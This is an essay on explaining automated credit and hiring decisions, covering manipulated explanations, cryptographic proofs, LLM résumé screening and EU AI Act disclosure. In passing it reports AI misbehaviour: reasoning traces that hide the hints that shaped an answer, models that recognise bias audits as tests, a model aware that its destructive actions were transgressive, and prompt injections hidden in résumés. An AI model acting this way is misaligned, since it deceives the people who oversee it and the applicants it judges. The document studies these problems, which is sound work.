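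Anyone with access to the model can test whether a counterfactual's suggested change leads to approval, but that test doesn't show whether a smaller change would also work. Many methods search for a counterfactual by starting from the applicant's file and making small improvements until no further step helps, so they can miss a smaller change that leads to approval. *Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated* (2021) shows that a firm can train a neural network to exploit this, and that several common methods are vulnerable. In the experiments in *Feature Attributions and Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated* (2021), the suggested changes were about equally large for two groups of people, as a fairness check would require, but after a tiny alteration to the starting file, the search found much smaller ones. A bank could use that alteration to give only the customers it liked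 an easier route to approval.

Every letter the bank sent would still be true, and would mislead an applicant only if she assumed that no smaller change would have worked. A search guaranteed to find the smallest change would prevent this, but a competitor could use those exact results to copy a tree model perfectly.

In 2019, Ulrich Aïvodji and colleagues described another way to mislead, which they called "fairwashing". A firm may summarise a complicated model with a short list of rules that makes mostly the same decisions. Many such lists fit about equally well, so the firm can search for the one that looks fairest. Suppose a model approves 300 of 500 men and 220 of 500 women. A rule list that differs only by approving 80 of the women the model refused would match 92% of the model's decisions and approve men and women at the same rate. An auditor who is told that the summary is 92% accurate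 should check which people are in the other 8%.

A summary of a model can be good evidence of fairness if the auditor knows where it departs from the model. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* therefore goes a little too far when it concludes that an explanation offered as evidence of fairness shows only that someone generated it. But the firm should not be the only one to measure how the summary differs from the model.

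### The critiques of 2026

Even a faithful explanation may not help a person show that a decision was wrong. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, discuss an applicant who learns from LIME that asking for a larger loan would have improved her chances. She suspects a mistake because that seems absurd. They prove that, even if her intuition is right, the explanation shows only that the model is wrong about some application similar to hers, and it may still be right about her. They reach similar conclusions about counterfactuals and Anchors, a method that finds a set of facts sufficient for the model's decision. Since most models make some mistakes, a bank has little reason to reverse a refusal on such evidence.

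The paper identifies three kinds of evidence that, by the bank's own standards, should change its mind. Two familiar kinds are a wrong entry in the file that would change the result and relevant facts that the model never considered. The third is disagreement among equally good models. Training a model involves some arbitrary choices, such as the random numbers the training starts from. Suppose the bank trains 100 models that differ only in such choices, and 35 of them would approve the applicant. The right decision is the one that her true chance of repaying, given the facts on file, would justify under the bank's own cut-off. Whichever decision that is, at least 35 of the models are wrong about her. A bank with no reason to prefer the model it happened to use should therefore accept that there is at least a 35% chance that it judged her wrongly.

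This would tell a refused applicant more than a list of factor weights would. Freiesleben and colleagues argue that the GDPR may already entitle her to it. Five months later, Germany's Federal Court made that less likely there by holding that the GDPR gives people no right to information about how scientifically sound a scoring model is. An applicant could reply that the 35% concerns her own case rather than the model in general, but no court has considered that argument.

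Freiesleben and colleagues also want people to be able to try other values in the model. They acknowledge that this could expose a firm's secrets and that training extra models costs money. They answer that a firm that cannot give people enough to contest a decision perhaps should not automate it. This is harsh for a €10-a-month phone contract but reasonable for a mortgage. The paper deliberately leaves discrimination aside. If an explanation reveals that a bank used a forbidden factor, the applicant has a legal objection whether or not the prediction about her was accurate.

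Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law*, makes a legal objection to the same methods. An applicant may learn that being 55 contributed 40% towards her refusal without learning why the bank was entitled to count her age. Górski calls the result a "regulatory fiction", in which firms formally comply with transparency duties but the people concerned gain little. Górski proposes that firms add a legal justification to the technical explanation. Under the Consumer Credit Directive, for instance, lenders may use only information that is relevant, necessary and proportionate, so a bank that counts an applicant's house moves would have to explain why that information meets the standard.

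The applicant in the earlier example could use such a justification, since she objects to the bank counting her moves. But Górski distinguishes how someone reaches a conclusion from how they defend it, and a bank can write a respectable justification for almost any refusal, including one that its model reached for other reasons. The bank should therefore have to justify the factors the model actually used, and someone still has to check what those were.

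*The Hollow Explanation* (SmarterArticles, 2026) describes a third critique, a systematic review in which Benjamin Fresz, Elena Dubovitskaya and Marco Huber found that most of the academic literature meant to connect the law with explanation methods fails to do so. An earlier paper by Fresz and others (2024) concluded that different laws require different properties, and that existing methods fall short most on correctness. These findings cover only existing research and methods, so better methods might still satisfy the law.

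Other researchers treat this as a matter of degree. *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* (2026) ranks methods by how well they could meet the AI Act's requirements, using properties such as faithfulness and robustness. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) proposes attaching a plain-language note to each explanation, listing which conclusions people can and cannot draw from it. For a loan counterfactual, the card might warn that another applicant with nearly the same file could get different advice. This would prevent some honest misunderstandings, but a dishonest firm could falsify the card as easily as the letter.

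Babic and Cohen (2023) call after-the-fact explanations "insincere-by-design" and recommend models that people can understand directly, although these may perform worse. SCHUFA's published points table is a model of this kind. Its explanation is the calculation itself, so no approximation is needed. This solves most of the problem if the firm really uses the table it published, but the applicant still cannot see whether it does.

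### Queries, inspection and replay

An auditor who can submit files to a model can test a letter without seeing a single parameter. The bank with the three-factor score told its applicant that it would have approved her with an income of €5,500, or with €4,000 and no missed payment. The auditor submits her file four times:

| Monthly income | Missed payments | Result if the letter is true |
|---|---|---|
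| €5,500 | 1 | Approval |
| €5,400 | 1 | Refusal |
| €4,000 | 0 | Approval |
| €3,900 | 0 | Refusal |

Four queries are enough because the letter makes precise claims. A claim such as "Your payment history was particularly important" would be much harder to test. Finding out whether the bank uses a factor it did not mention also takes many more queries.

The applicant can hardly check this herself. She would have to collect many decisions and explanations and look for contradictions, which Yadav and colleagues consider infeasible for individual customers. They also cite a 2024 result by Robi Bhattacharjee and Ulrike von Luxburg that this kind of audit is hard even in principle. Each LIME explanation applies only to files close to one person's, and two real customers' files are rarely that close.

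A dishonest bank could give the auditor access to a different model from the one it uses on customers. An auditor can make this harder by submitting realistic test applications through the same channel as ordinary ones, so that the bank does not know which are tests. *FairProof* (Yadav, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) also points out that the result of an outside audit depends on the test data, that people have to trust the auditor, and that the audit may leak details of the model.

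A court-appointed expert can inspect the software under confidential review. She could find Slack's detector and second rule, which queries might miss. Her work depends on the firm's cooperation, and with a large neural network she still has to run the model much as an auditor would. She also needs some assurance that the model she was given is the one that refused the applicant, since the bank may have retrained it or removed its faults when the complaint arrived.

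Logs help an expert check that an explanation matches the model. For each decision, the firm stores the applicant's file as it was that day, the version of the model, the score, the cut-off and the explanation. The expert runs the stored model on the stored file. If the applicant's letter gives 87% and the rerun gives 91%, something has changed. The firm has to keep every version of its model and any random numbers that affect the result. The one year of storage that section 37a requires would not be enough in a dispute as slow as CK's.

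A replay cannot show that the data were wrong from the start. It also doesn't stop a firm from rewriting its log and model together before the expert arrives, unless the firm gave an outside party a fingerprint of both in advance.

### Proving a decision without showing the model

In 2017, Joshua Kroll and six colleagues proposed in *Accountable Algorithms* that organisations use cryptography to show that they applied the same rule to everyone, while keeping the rule secret. The method starts with a commitment, a fingerprint of the model. To make one, the bank would take the numbers in its two-factor model (4, −1.5, −0.3 and the 95% cut-off), append a long random number, and run them all through a standard function that turns any input into a short string. If the bank changed −0.3 to −0.4, the string would be completely different.

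Nobody can work out the numbers from the string, and the bank cannot find a second model that produces the same one. The random number matters most for simple models, because a competitor could otherwise try plausible weights until the strings matched. The bank then does the following:

1. It publishes the string before it makes any decisions.
2. It scores the applicant and sends her the decision and the explanation.
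3. It attaches a zero-knowledge proof, a file which shows that the bank knows numbers that match the published string and produce this result from her data.
4. Her software, or a consumer group's, checks the proof against the string.

To make the proof, the bank's computer rewrites the calculation as a long series of small equations. It encodes all the intermediate results so that one false step would cause errors almost everywhere in the encoding. The checking software tests a few random places in it, so a false calculation has practically no chance of passing. Random numbers mask the values the software sees, so the proof reveals nothing about the model beyond what the decision and the explanation already do.

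Everyone must be able to see the same string. If the bank could send each applicant a different string, it could use a different model for each.

A proof for a counterfactual needs only two runs of the model, one on the applicant's real file and one on the altered file. Proving that no smaller change would have worked is much harder. LIME needs hundreds of runs, and ExpProof, a system by Yadav and colleagues, makes proving its explanations manageable. The bank and the customer each contribute a random number to the choice of altered files, so the bank cannot pick files that make it look good. The bank then proves that the model gave the scores it used, 300 of them in the main tests. Finally, it proves that LIME's formula fits these scores almost as well as possible, which takes less work than proving every step of the search for the formula.

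FairProof instead proves a measure of fairness for each applicant. The measure is a distance, and if her other details change by less than that distance, the decision does not depend on a protected characteristic such as sex. If changing her sex alone would reverse the decision, the distance is zero.

| System | What it proves | Model | Time to make a proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| FairProof, by Yadav and colleagues | How far one decision is independent of a protected characteristic | Neural networks with 6 to 10 hidden neurons | 1.17 minutes on average for German credit data |
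| ExpProof, by Yadav and colleagues | That the bank computed a LIME explanation correctly | Neural networks with two layers of 16 neurons | Up to about 1.5 minutes |
| ExpProof, with LIME applied at the nearest point where the decision changes | The same | The same | 4.85 minutes |

An ordinary ExpProof proof is easy for the customer to check. Checking took at most about 0.12 seconds, and the file was no larger than 13 kilobytes. A lender that refuses 500 people a year could make all its proofs in 12.5 hours on one powerful server. The obstacle is the size of the models. Besides neural networks, ExpProof handled collections of five or six decision trees, but a lender may use several hundred. Converting the neural networks to a form the proof software could handle also lowered their accuracy by about one percentage point.

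Some kinds of proof work on larger models. *FairZK* (Zhang and Dong, 2025) reports a fairness proof for a model with 47 million parameters, generated in 343 seconds. The system avoids proving many separate predictions by using derived limits on how unfair a model can be and faster proofs for the calculations involved. It therefore suits a regulator who wants to know whether the model as a whole is fair, but it does not explain any individual refusal.

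### What a proof leaves open

A valid ExpProof proof shows that the bank ran LIME correctly on the model it committed to, but not that LIME described that model well. Yadav and colleagues acknowledge that a firm could train a biased model to produce harmless-looking explanations, and a misleading explanation would then have a valid proof. Slack's trick would be somewhat harder to use because ExpProof assumes that the model's general structure is public, which would reveal a separate detector. Someone could still try to train the same behaviour into the parameters.

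Preventing this would also require a proof of how the firm trained the model. *ZKBoost* (2026) is a paper on such proofs for XGBoost, a widely used method for building models from many decision trees. But a firm can train a model exactly as described and still use records that reflect years of discrimination.

Fairness proofs have gaps too. FairProof checks whether changing the protected characteristic itself would change the decision, so a model that never receives a person's nationality but penalises neighbourhoods where many immigrants live could pass. Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026) showed in *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* that a model can pass a cryptographic audit on test data its maker already knew and still fail on new data. The auditor should therefore choose fresh data after the firm has committed to its model.

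A proof about the model cannot establish that the facts in an applicant's file are true. For example, a bank can prove that its model refused an applicant because of a missed payment in her file, even if the file is wrong and someone else missed the payment.

For a single disputed loan, the commitment may be the most useful part of the cryptography, and it takes the least computation. A computer can produce one in seconds, even for a large model. If the bank publishes a commitment whenever it updates its model and keeps proper logs, a court's expert can later check that the model she receives matches the commitment from the time of the refusal. She can then run the model on the applicant's file and compare the result with the score in the applicant's letter. Since the expert may see the model in confidence, the bank does not need a zero-knowledge proof. Such proofs would be worth the extra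 computation if thousands of refused applicants wanted the same assurance and nobody would pay for an expert in every case.

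## Explaining decisions made with large language models

The banks in the previous sections scored people from files with named entries, such as debts and income. Large language models can read ordinary text, and employers now use them to screen job applications. Suppose a hospital gets 300 applications for an office job. It uses a vendor's software to send each application to a language model run by a third company, along with the job advertisement and an instruction to score the applicant from 0 to 100. Staff read only the 20 applications with the highest scores, the lowest of which is 78. One applicant scores 71, and the hospital rejects her without anyone reading her application.

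The model splits all this text into short pieces called tokens. Using billions of parameters, it calculates how likely each possible token is to come next, and the software picks one. The score of 71 is text produced this way. Nothing in the model corresponds to the 1.5 points that the invented bank took off for an unpaid debt. A year of experience may count for more or less depending on everything else in the application, including how the applicant worded it.

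### What "actually applied" can mean here

The hospital owes the applicant an explanation even though it did not build the model and cannot inspect it. Cutter's *Explain Yourself* points out that an organisation using another company's tools is still the controller under the GDPR, so the hospital cannot just refer the applicant to the vendor.

In CK's case, the Court of Justice required an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied". The hospital can describe the procedure by stating which documents and instruction the model received, what score it produced and where the cut-off lay. The principles are harder to describe because the model may be instructed to consider only experience and qualifications, but other factors may also affect its score.

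The Court also held that a model's complexity does not excuse a firm from explaining its decision. On a strict reading, this would rule out rejecting people by language model alone, because no one can trace a score back through billions of parameters to its causes. A more lenient reading relies on the Court's suggestion that it might be enough to tell CK how different data would have changed her result. The hospital can find that out by having the vendor rerun the model with different data. No court appears to have chosen between these readings. The lenient one fits the judgment better, but it still requires the hospital to test the model rather than repeat whatever reason the model generates.

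Decisions that use a language model are easier to explain when a person makes them. Suppose a bank's language model summarises a loan file for a clerk, who reads the summary and refuses the loan. The clerk can give her own reasons, and the bank can show the applicant the summary. If it mentions a debt the applicant has paid but leaves out the payment, she will see the mistake. But if the clerk almost always follows the summary, the bank also has to explain why the model produced that summary.

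### Asking the model for its reasons

The easiest way to get an explanation is to ask the model for one. The answer will be fluent and specific to the application, but the model generates it by the same process as the score, and it is not guaranteed to describe what produced that score.

*A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (Luo, Nahian and colleagues, 2026) reproduces an example in which researchers asked GPT-3.5, a model now several years old, to choose between two candidates for a nursing job. Over 100 trials, it preferred a 26-year-old woman to a 54-year-old man 74% of the time. When the researchers swapped only the sexes, it preferred the 54-year-old, now a woman, 70% of the time. Its explanations often mentioned skills and age but never gave sex as a reason.

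A model's stated reasons still have some value. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) had 18 models make predictions about people, such as which employees would soon leave their jobs. Other models then guessed how each one would judge a similar person, with and without seeing its explanation. Seeing the explanations produced 11 to 37% of the possible improvement in these guesses. But 5 to 15% of the explanations, and about 6 to 9% of those from the leading models, were so misleading that all five guessing models got the similar person's case wrong. At the leading models' rate, around 20 of the hospital's 280 rejection letters would seriously mislead their recipients.

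An applicant can easily catch some false reasons, such as a claim that she has no payroll experience when her CV lists it. Rastogi (2026), in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, asked small models to pick an answer from several short profiles and to name what a rejected profile lacked. About 32% of the specific complaints were wrong because the profile contained the fact. Rastogi also added the supposedly missing fact and asked again. In one group of three models, adding the fact changed the choice more often than adding an irrelevant sentence did, but a second group of three showed no clear effect. The tests used quiz questions about films and people, so the rates may not hold for job applications.

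An explanation can give a true reason for a refusal and still not help the person get approved. In one case in *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar V, 2026), a family applying for public housing had too many assets and already owned a home, either of which ruled it out. The model's letter mentioned only the assets, so a family that followed it would be refused again because of the home. Of 17,859 explanations that fully stated at least one true reason, 37% would have left the person refused after acting on them. The best models gave workable explanations in 92 to 99% of cases with several reasons, and asking for every reason helped most of the other models. In those tests, fixed rules made the decision and the language model only wrote it up, so a public office with a similar system could avoid the problem by generating the list of reasons directly from the rules.

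Luo and colleagues suggest changing the decision to fit the explanation. A second model lists the facts in the application, checks which ones the explanation relies on, and deletes the rest. The first model then decides again, seeing only the edited application. If the explanation did not mention the applicant's sex, the new decision cannot depend on it, provided the second model removed every sign of it, such as a women's rugby club on the CV. In tests with planted hints, the correlation between a fact's real influence and how often the explanations cited it rose from 0.27 to 0.87 for one model and from 0.34 to 0.92 for another.

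### What reasoning traces leave out

Many newer models write a reasoning trace before they answer. The trace can influence the answer, so it looks like better evidence than a reason written afterwards.

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tested whether a model's reasoning trace, the reasoning it writes out before answering, shows what influenced its answer. They added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a note that a professor favoured a certain answer, and looked at the cases in which the hint changed the model's answer. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet's traces acknowledged the hint in only 25% of those cases, and those of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, in 39%.

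Young repeated the experiment with 12 models whose parameters are public. Hints changed 10,276 answers, and the share of traces that acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% depending on the model. DeepSeek-R1 reached 74.8%, nearly twice Anthropic's figure. Young's hints were more explicit, the model may have changed, and the language model that judged the traces may have counted more of them as acknowledging the hint. The results depend heavily on the judging method, since a second method put the average across all the models at 82.6% rather than 69.7%.

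The rate of acknowledgment in the traces also depended on the kind of hint: 79.4% for a stolen answer key, 53.9% for a professor's opinion, and 35.5% for the model's own supposed earlier answer. A recruiter's remark left in an applicant's file is more like the professor's opinion than the stolen key, so the trace might well omit it. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies* (2026) similarly concludes that faithfulness depends on where and how a hint reaches the model.

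Anthropic had meanwhile stopped relying on these tests. In its 2025 document on Claude Sonnet 4.5, quoted by Mayne and colleagues, it wrote that it had no "viable dedicated evaluations for reasoning faithfulness". It explained in other documents that newer models hardly used the hints any more. *Hint-based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work*, a project at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, tested this on thirty models in 2026 and found that all of them still followed hints. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models followed wrong hints fairly often and rarely mentioned them. Traces were also less likely to acknowledge a hint when it pointed to the right answer than when it pointed to a wrong one. So even if the hospital's model rejects the right person, its trace may not show what led to the rejection.

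*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) defends reasoning traces, arguing that a trace can be faithful without mentioning the hint. That is reasonable if "faithful" means that what the trace contains is accurate, but it does not help an applicant whose sex influenced the decision and was left out of the trace. A trace can also contain steps that do not affect the answer. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) measured which steps did and found that a planted cue sharply reduced their number, so a reader may be following an argument that the model did not need.

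### Changing one detail and running the model again

Counterfactual tests avoid the model's own account altogether, because they compare only the scores of the original application and an altered one.

In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) made male and female versions of 2,484 résumés with identical work history, education and skills. Five models, each prompted to act as either an ordinary recruiter or a senior expert, estimated a salary for every version. The men's average was higher in all ten combinations of model and role, by 0.98 to 2.82%. The versions also differed in descriptive phrases such as "people manager" and "technical lead", so the researchers used 300 of the résumés to separate the effect of these phrases from that of the gender cues. The name, title and pronouns alone raised the men's estimates in three of four models in the ordinary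 recruiter's role, but in only one of four in the expert's. These cues hardly ever had a measurable effect on how warm or assertive the adjectives in the written recommendations were. Someone who read only the recommendations could therefore have missed the effect on the salary estimates.

In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) sent 40,726 requests to five recent large language models, varying only the names on job applications, credit files and emergency patients' records. None of their 36 planned comparisons between racial groups showed a statistically significant difference after they corrected for the number of comparisons. Candidates listed first gained 0.11 places in the ranking, about as large an effect as any other. When the researchers gave the models sets of applications that were identical except for the names, the models ranked them all equal. Asked what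 the request was for, the models described it as a fairness or bias test 89% of the time. A hospital that tests its software this way may therefore learn little about how the software treats real applicants.

*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) compared fourteen models and found that some favoured names common among Black Americans, while one favoured names common among white Americans. Results also depend on how the software prompts the model. *Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, 2026) tested four models on 210 résumés and found that numerical scores generally reflected differences in qualifications better than pass-or-fail answers did. When the models compared two résumés, the order of the résumés could change which one they chose. A study that finds one model fair therefore does not show that another model is fair, or even that the same model is fair in different software, so the hospital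 needs tests of the combination it uses.

### When the same file gets different scores

The hospital's vendor cannot tell whether altering an application changed its score by running the altered version once, because the unaltered application may also get a different score the second time. Most systems pick each token partly at random, and a number called the temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature 0 the software always picks the most likely token, but tiny differences in how the computers carry out the calculation can still change which token is most likely.

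In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), two models repeated the same judgments. Their verdicts flipped 13.3% and 13.9% of the time at temperature 1, and 2.8% and 7.9% of the time at temperature 0. In *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026), exact repeats at temperature 0 gave distinct outputs in about 24% of runs for one model and 9% for another, although many differed only slightly in wording. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that this technical variation matters a lot when the model gives a token a probability between 0.2 and 0.8, but hardly at all when the probability is close to 0 or 1. Borderline applicants are likely to fall in that middle range.

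Customers cannot always turn off a language model's randomness. *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI* (2026), a study of medical records, reports that Claude Opus 4.8 rejected the temperature setting on Amazon's Bedrock service and that the researchers could not fix the random seed either.

The remedy is to run each version many times. Suppose the vendor runs the rejected applicant's file 100 times and the score reaches the cut-off of 78 in 40 runs. With a payroll certificate added, it reaches the cut-off in 55 of another 100. The difference is 15 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1 to 29, so the certificate probably helps. With only ten runs of each version, the margin of error would be about 43 points either side, too wide to tell whether the certificate helps. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of two points, the vendor would need about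 9,400 runs of each version. Tests on one application can therefore detect a strong influence, but detecting a small bias like the one Keita and colleagues found requires many people's applications.

The applicant should also know about the 40 successes out of 100, because they mean that her rejection was partly bad luck. Her case is similar to that of the loan applicant whom 35 of 100 equally good models would have approved. If chance helped determine her score, it was part of the procedure actually applied, and an explanation that mentions only her qualifications leaves it out. The hospital could reduce the role of chance by averaging several runs before it rejects anyone.

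Counterfactual tests also reveal only the effects that someone thinks to test. The vendor can check the effect of the applicant's name, her age, a career break or a missing certificate. If the model marked her down for using a format common in another country, no one will find out unless someone tries a different format.

### Looking for causes inside the model

Interpretability researchers look inside a model for patterns of activity that correspond to a concept, then strengthen or suppress them to see whether the output changes. In principle, a developer could suppress the patterns that represent the applicant's sex and score her application again. That could reveal the effect of hints such as the rugby club, which changing her name would miss.

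So far, developers have mainly used these methods to study how their models behave in general. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5*, a June 2026 system card (a developer's report on a model's abilities and risks), also covers Claude Mythos 5. In it, Anthropic reports analyses indicating that Mythos 5 was aware that some of its reckless or destructive actions were transgressive. Anthropic also found that the model did not always say when it was aware of being tested. Both results show that these methods can detect things a trace leaves out, but neither comes close to listing everything that produced one answer.

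The hospital and its vendor cannot do this work themselves because they have no access to the internals of a hosted model. An applicant with strong evidence of discrimination could ask a court to have an expert examine the model at the developer's premises. The expert might confirm that the model used a particular factor. Showing that the model used no improper factor would be much harder, because a model can represent the same information in several places, and suppressing one of them may not remove it.

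### Why developers withhold the full trace

The hospital may not have the complete reasoning trace. According to the Redwood project, customers see only a summary of the trace from Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, Claude Fable 5, Claude Sonnet 5 and all the GPT and Gemini models it tested.

The main commercial reason for hiding a model's reasoning traces is to prevent distillation, which means training a weaker model on the outputs of a stronger one. Full traces make distillation more effective because a rival's model can learn from every step as well as from the answer. OpenAI cited competitive advantage as one of its reasons for hiding the traces of its o1 model in September 2024. In May 2025 Anthropic began summarising long traces, though customers who needed the full text could ask for it.

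Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), the most detailed account of the threat, accuses three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. DeepSeek's prompts asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step. Moonshot later tried to reconstruct Claude's reasoning traces. In response, Anthropic built tools to detect requests designed to draw out reasoning, and it is working to make Claude's outputs less useful for distillation. This is one company's account of its competitors, but it shows that at least one developer considers reasoning traces worth protecting.

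An applicant has good reason to want the full reasoning trace rather than just the final answer. Using a rough keyword count, Young found signs of the planted hint in about 87.5% of traces but only 28.6% of final answers. For one OpenAI model, the figures were 93% and zero. A summary of the trace might omit such an admission without her knowing. She can also argue that the trace is her personal data. In *Nowak* (2017), the Court of Justice held that an examiner's comments on a candidate's answers are the candidate's personal data, and a trace that comments on her application is hard to distinguish from those comments.

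A single trace is of almost no use to a rival. The smallest distillation campaign that Anthropic described involved more than 150,000 exchanges, whereas the hospital's applicant wants only the trace for her own application. The danger comes from automatically giving every customer full traces, since a customer may be the one copying the model. A developer could instead store each trace and release it when an identified person disputes a decision. It would have to remove anything about other applicants, and the trace might be hard to read, since Anthropic describes Mythos 5's reasoning as somewhat denser and harder to interpret than that of earlier models. Still, the risk of distillation is a much better reason for restricting bulk access to traces than for refusing this applicant hers.

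### Who owes what under the AI Act

The AI Act divides duties between the provider, which develops a high-risk system or has it developed, and the deployer, which uses it. In the example, the vendor is the provider and the hospital is the deployer. The company that runs the language model is the provider of a general-purpose AI model and has separate duties.

Article 86 requires the deployer to explain the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision, according to the text in Springlex's *Article 86 Right to explanation of individual decision-making* (2024). The applicant cannot use this article to demand anything from the vendor or the model's developer. The *Enlightenment 4.0 Business manual* (2025), from Austria's social affairs ministry (Sozialministerium), offers case studies and template letters for firms that have to write such explanations. A companion *Enlightenment 4.0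 Consumer manual* (2025) includes a template request under Article 86.

Article 13 of the EU AI Act is meant to enable the deployer to explain its decisions. The provider must make a high-risk system transparent enough for the deployer to interpret its output and use it properly, and must supply instructions for use. Agent Liability EU's commentary, *EU AI Act Article 13*, argues that a clear manual cannot make up for an opaque system, but accepts that the instructions may supply what a score alone lacks. Only the second view is workable for language models, since no vendor can make the model itself easy to interpret. Article 13 is one of the duties postponed to December 2027, but the hospital's duty under the GDPR applies now.

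The largest information gap is between the vendor and the model's developer. Article 53 requires the developer to give firms that build on its model some documentation, such as what the model can do and how to integrate it, but nothing about individual outputs. If the hospital uses an ordinary chatbot instead of a vendor's system to rank the applications, Article 25 can make the hospital the provider. It would then have to provide the explanation and be responsible for the design, while knowing even less about the system than a specialist vendor would.

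The hospital's contract therefore has to give it the exact version of the model, notice before that version changes or disappears, the vendor's full instruction, the settings, and the right to run old applications again. Notice matters because models can be retired, which is why Keita and colleagues had to leave GPT-3.5 out of their follow-up experiment.

### What the hospital can be expected to do

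Most of what the applicant needs does not require anyone to understand the inside of the model.

| Duty | What it takes | What it tells the applicant |
|---|---|---|
| Disclose the inputs | A copy of everything about her that went into the model | Whether the software left out a page or included a stray remark |
| Disclose the instruction | The vendor's consent, or a decision on its claim of secrecy | What the hospital asked the model to look for |
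| Keep a log | The model version, settings, full input, score, cut-off and any trace | Which system rejected her, and when |
| Replay the decision | Access to the same version and many runs | How far her score depended on chance |
| Test named factors | Altered files, with enough runs of each | Whether a particular fact made a large difference |

The instruction given to the model comes closest to the principles behind the decision. A vendor may call it a trade secret because a rival could easily copy a page of text. But an applicant can hardly contest the result without knowing whether the hospital asked for five years' experience or for "a good cultural fit". If the vendor insists on secrecy, the court or authority could give her the criteria without the exact wording.

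The log should also record who could change the instruction and where each piece of text came from. Roy and colleagues hid commands to the model in résumés. Without safeguards, the models obeyed about 96% of the time, and clearly separating the résumé from the instructions reduced this to below 6%. If one of the 20 successful applicants had hidden such a command, the expert could find it in the log. Rerunning the language model may not reproduce the score exactly, as rerunning a bank's model should, so she has to check whether 71 falls within the normal range of the reruns.

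A complete account of why the model produced 71 is not feasible now, and a law that demanded one would only encourage firms to make it up. The hospital can write something like this instead:

> We received 300 applications. A language model scored them, and our staff read the 20 with the highest scores. Your application scored 71 out of 100, and the lowest of the 20 scored 78. We have attached the model's name and version, our instruction to it, and the documents it received about you. The model can give the same application different scores, so we ran yours 100 more times, and it reached 78 in 40 of those runs. It reached 78 in 55 runs when we added a payroll certificate, and in 42 when we used a man's name. Chance could easily explain the difference between 40 and 42. We do not know everything that influenced your score. If you disagree with the result, an employee will read your application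 and decide again.

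## Disclosing to regulators what the public does not see

The applicant gets an explanation of her case from the hospital, and the company whose language model gave her a score of 71 does not have to explain that score to her. Under the AI Act, the company answers to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models. The Office can obtain almost any information about the model but must protect the developer's trade secrets, and the public gets a summary.

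In CK's case, the Court of Justice required a firm that claims a trade secret to show it to an authority or court, which then decides how much the affected person receives. The AI Act extends this disclosure to whole models and doesn't require anyone to complain first, but it doesn't extend the duty to decide what affected people receive. The AI Office examines a model to find out whether its developer has obeyed the law and whether the model is dangerous, and can do so without telling anyone else what it found.

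*Authority-Mediated Trade Secrecy in the AI Act* (Margoni and King, 2026) argues that the reasoning in CK's case should carry over in full. A developer that leaves information out of its public summary would have to prove that the information is a trade secret, and the AI Office would decide the claim and give reasons that a court could review. This would be good practice, but the legal basis is weaker than in CK's case. The Court started from a right that CK held personally, while the Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish only a summary of their training data.

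Secrecy can also protect public safety, which is rarely a concern with credit scores. A developer that tests whether its model could help someone make a biological weapon has to record the questions, the answers and any ways around the model's safeguards. A regulator needs these details to judge the test, but publishing them would help anyone who wanted to make such a weapon.

### What developers must hand over

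Article 53 requires every developer of a general-purpose model to document how it designed, trained and tested the model, and to give this documentation to the AI Office on request. A developer that publishes its model's parameters under a free and open-source licence is exempt, unless the model poses "systemic risk", the danger that a highly capable model could cause large-scale harm. The Act presumes this risk if training took more than 10^25 calculations. Under Article 55, developers of models with systemic risk must also test the models, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The tests must include attempts to make the models misbehave.

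The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. *Article 91* (European Commission) lets it demand the documentation and any other information it needs to check compliance. *Article 92* (European Commission) lets it, or independent experts it appoints, evaluate a model with access to the model and its source code. It may do this to check compliance only if the information it already has is insufficient, but this condition does not apply when it investigates systemic risks. A developer that refuses access or gives misleading answers risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm blog WSGR Data Advisor (2026). For a developer with a turnover of €40 billion, the maximum is €1.2 billion.

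Source code reveals little about a trained model, so the other kinds of access matter more. Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), the European Commission can ask for the model's parameters, access to the computers that run it, and the ability to inspect and change its internal state while it works. It can ask for everything the developer's own employees can use. An evaluator could then suppress a pattern inside the model and see what changes, which the hospital and its vendor cannot do. The Commission can also make the developer turn off any logging of the evaluation, presumably so the developer cannot learn the test questions and train the model to pass.

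Article 78 obliges officials and outside experts to protect trade secrets, including source code. In Margoni and King's reading, it limits what the authorities may pass on but gives developers no grounds to withhold information from them.

The implementing regulation also specifies what a claim of secrecy must contain, which the Court left open in CK's case. Once the Commission has opened proceedings that could lead to a fine, it can require a firm to justify its claims document by document, supply a redacted version and briefly describe what it has blacked out. If the firm does not comply, the Commission may treat the information as not secret. If the Commission rejects a claim, the firm has a week to object, and the Commission can then order disclosure in a reasoned decision. A data protection authority could use much the same procedure for a credit agency. But these rules mainly determine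 what an accused developer may see of the case against it, and do not give the public a right to read the file.

### When national authorities may see source code

National authorities supervise high-risk systems such as the vendor's recruitment software. Article 74 gives them full access to the documentation and to the data the provider used to train and test the system. They can get the source code only on a reasoned request, and only if two conditions are met:

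- They need the code to assess whether the system meets the Act's requirements.
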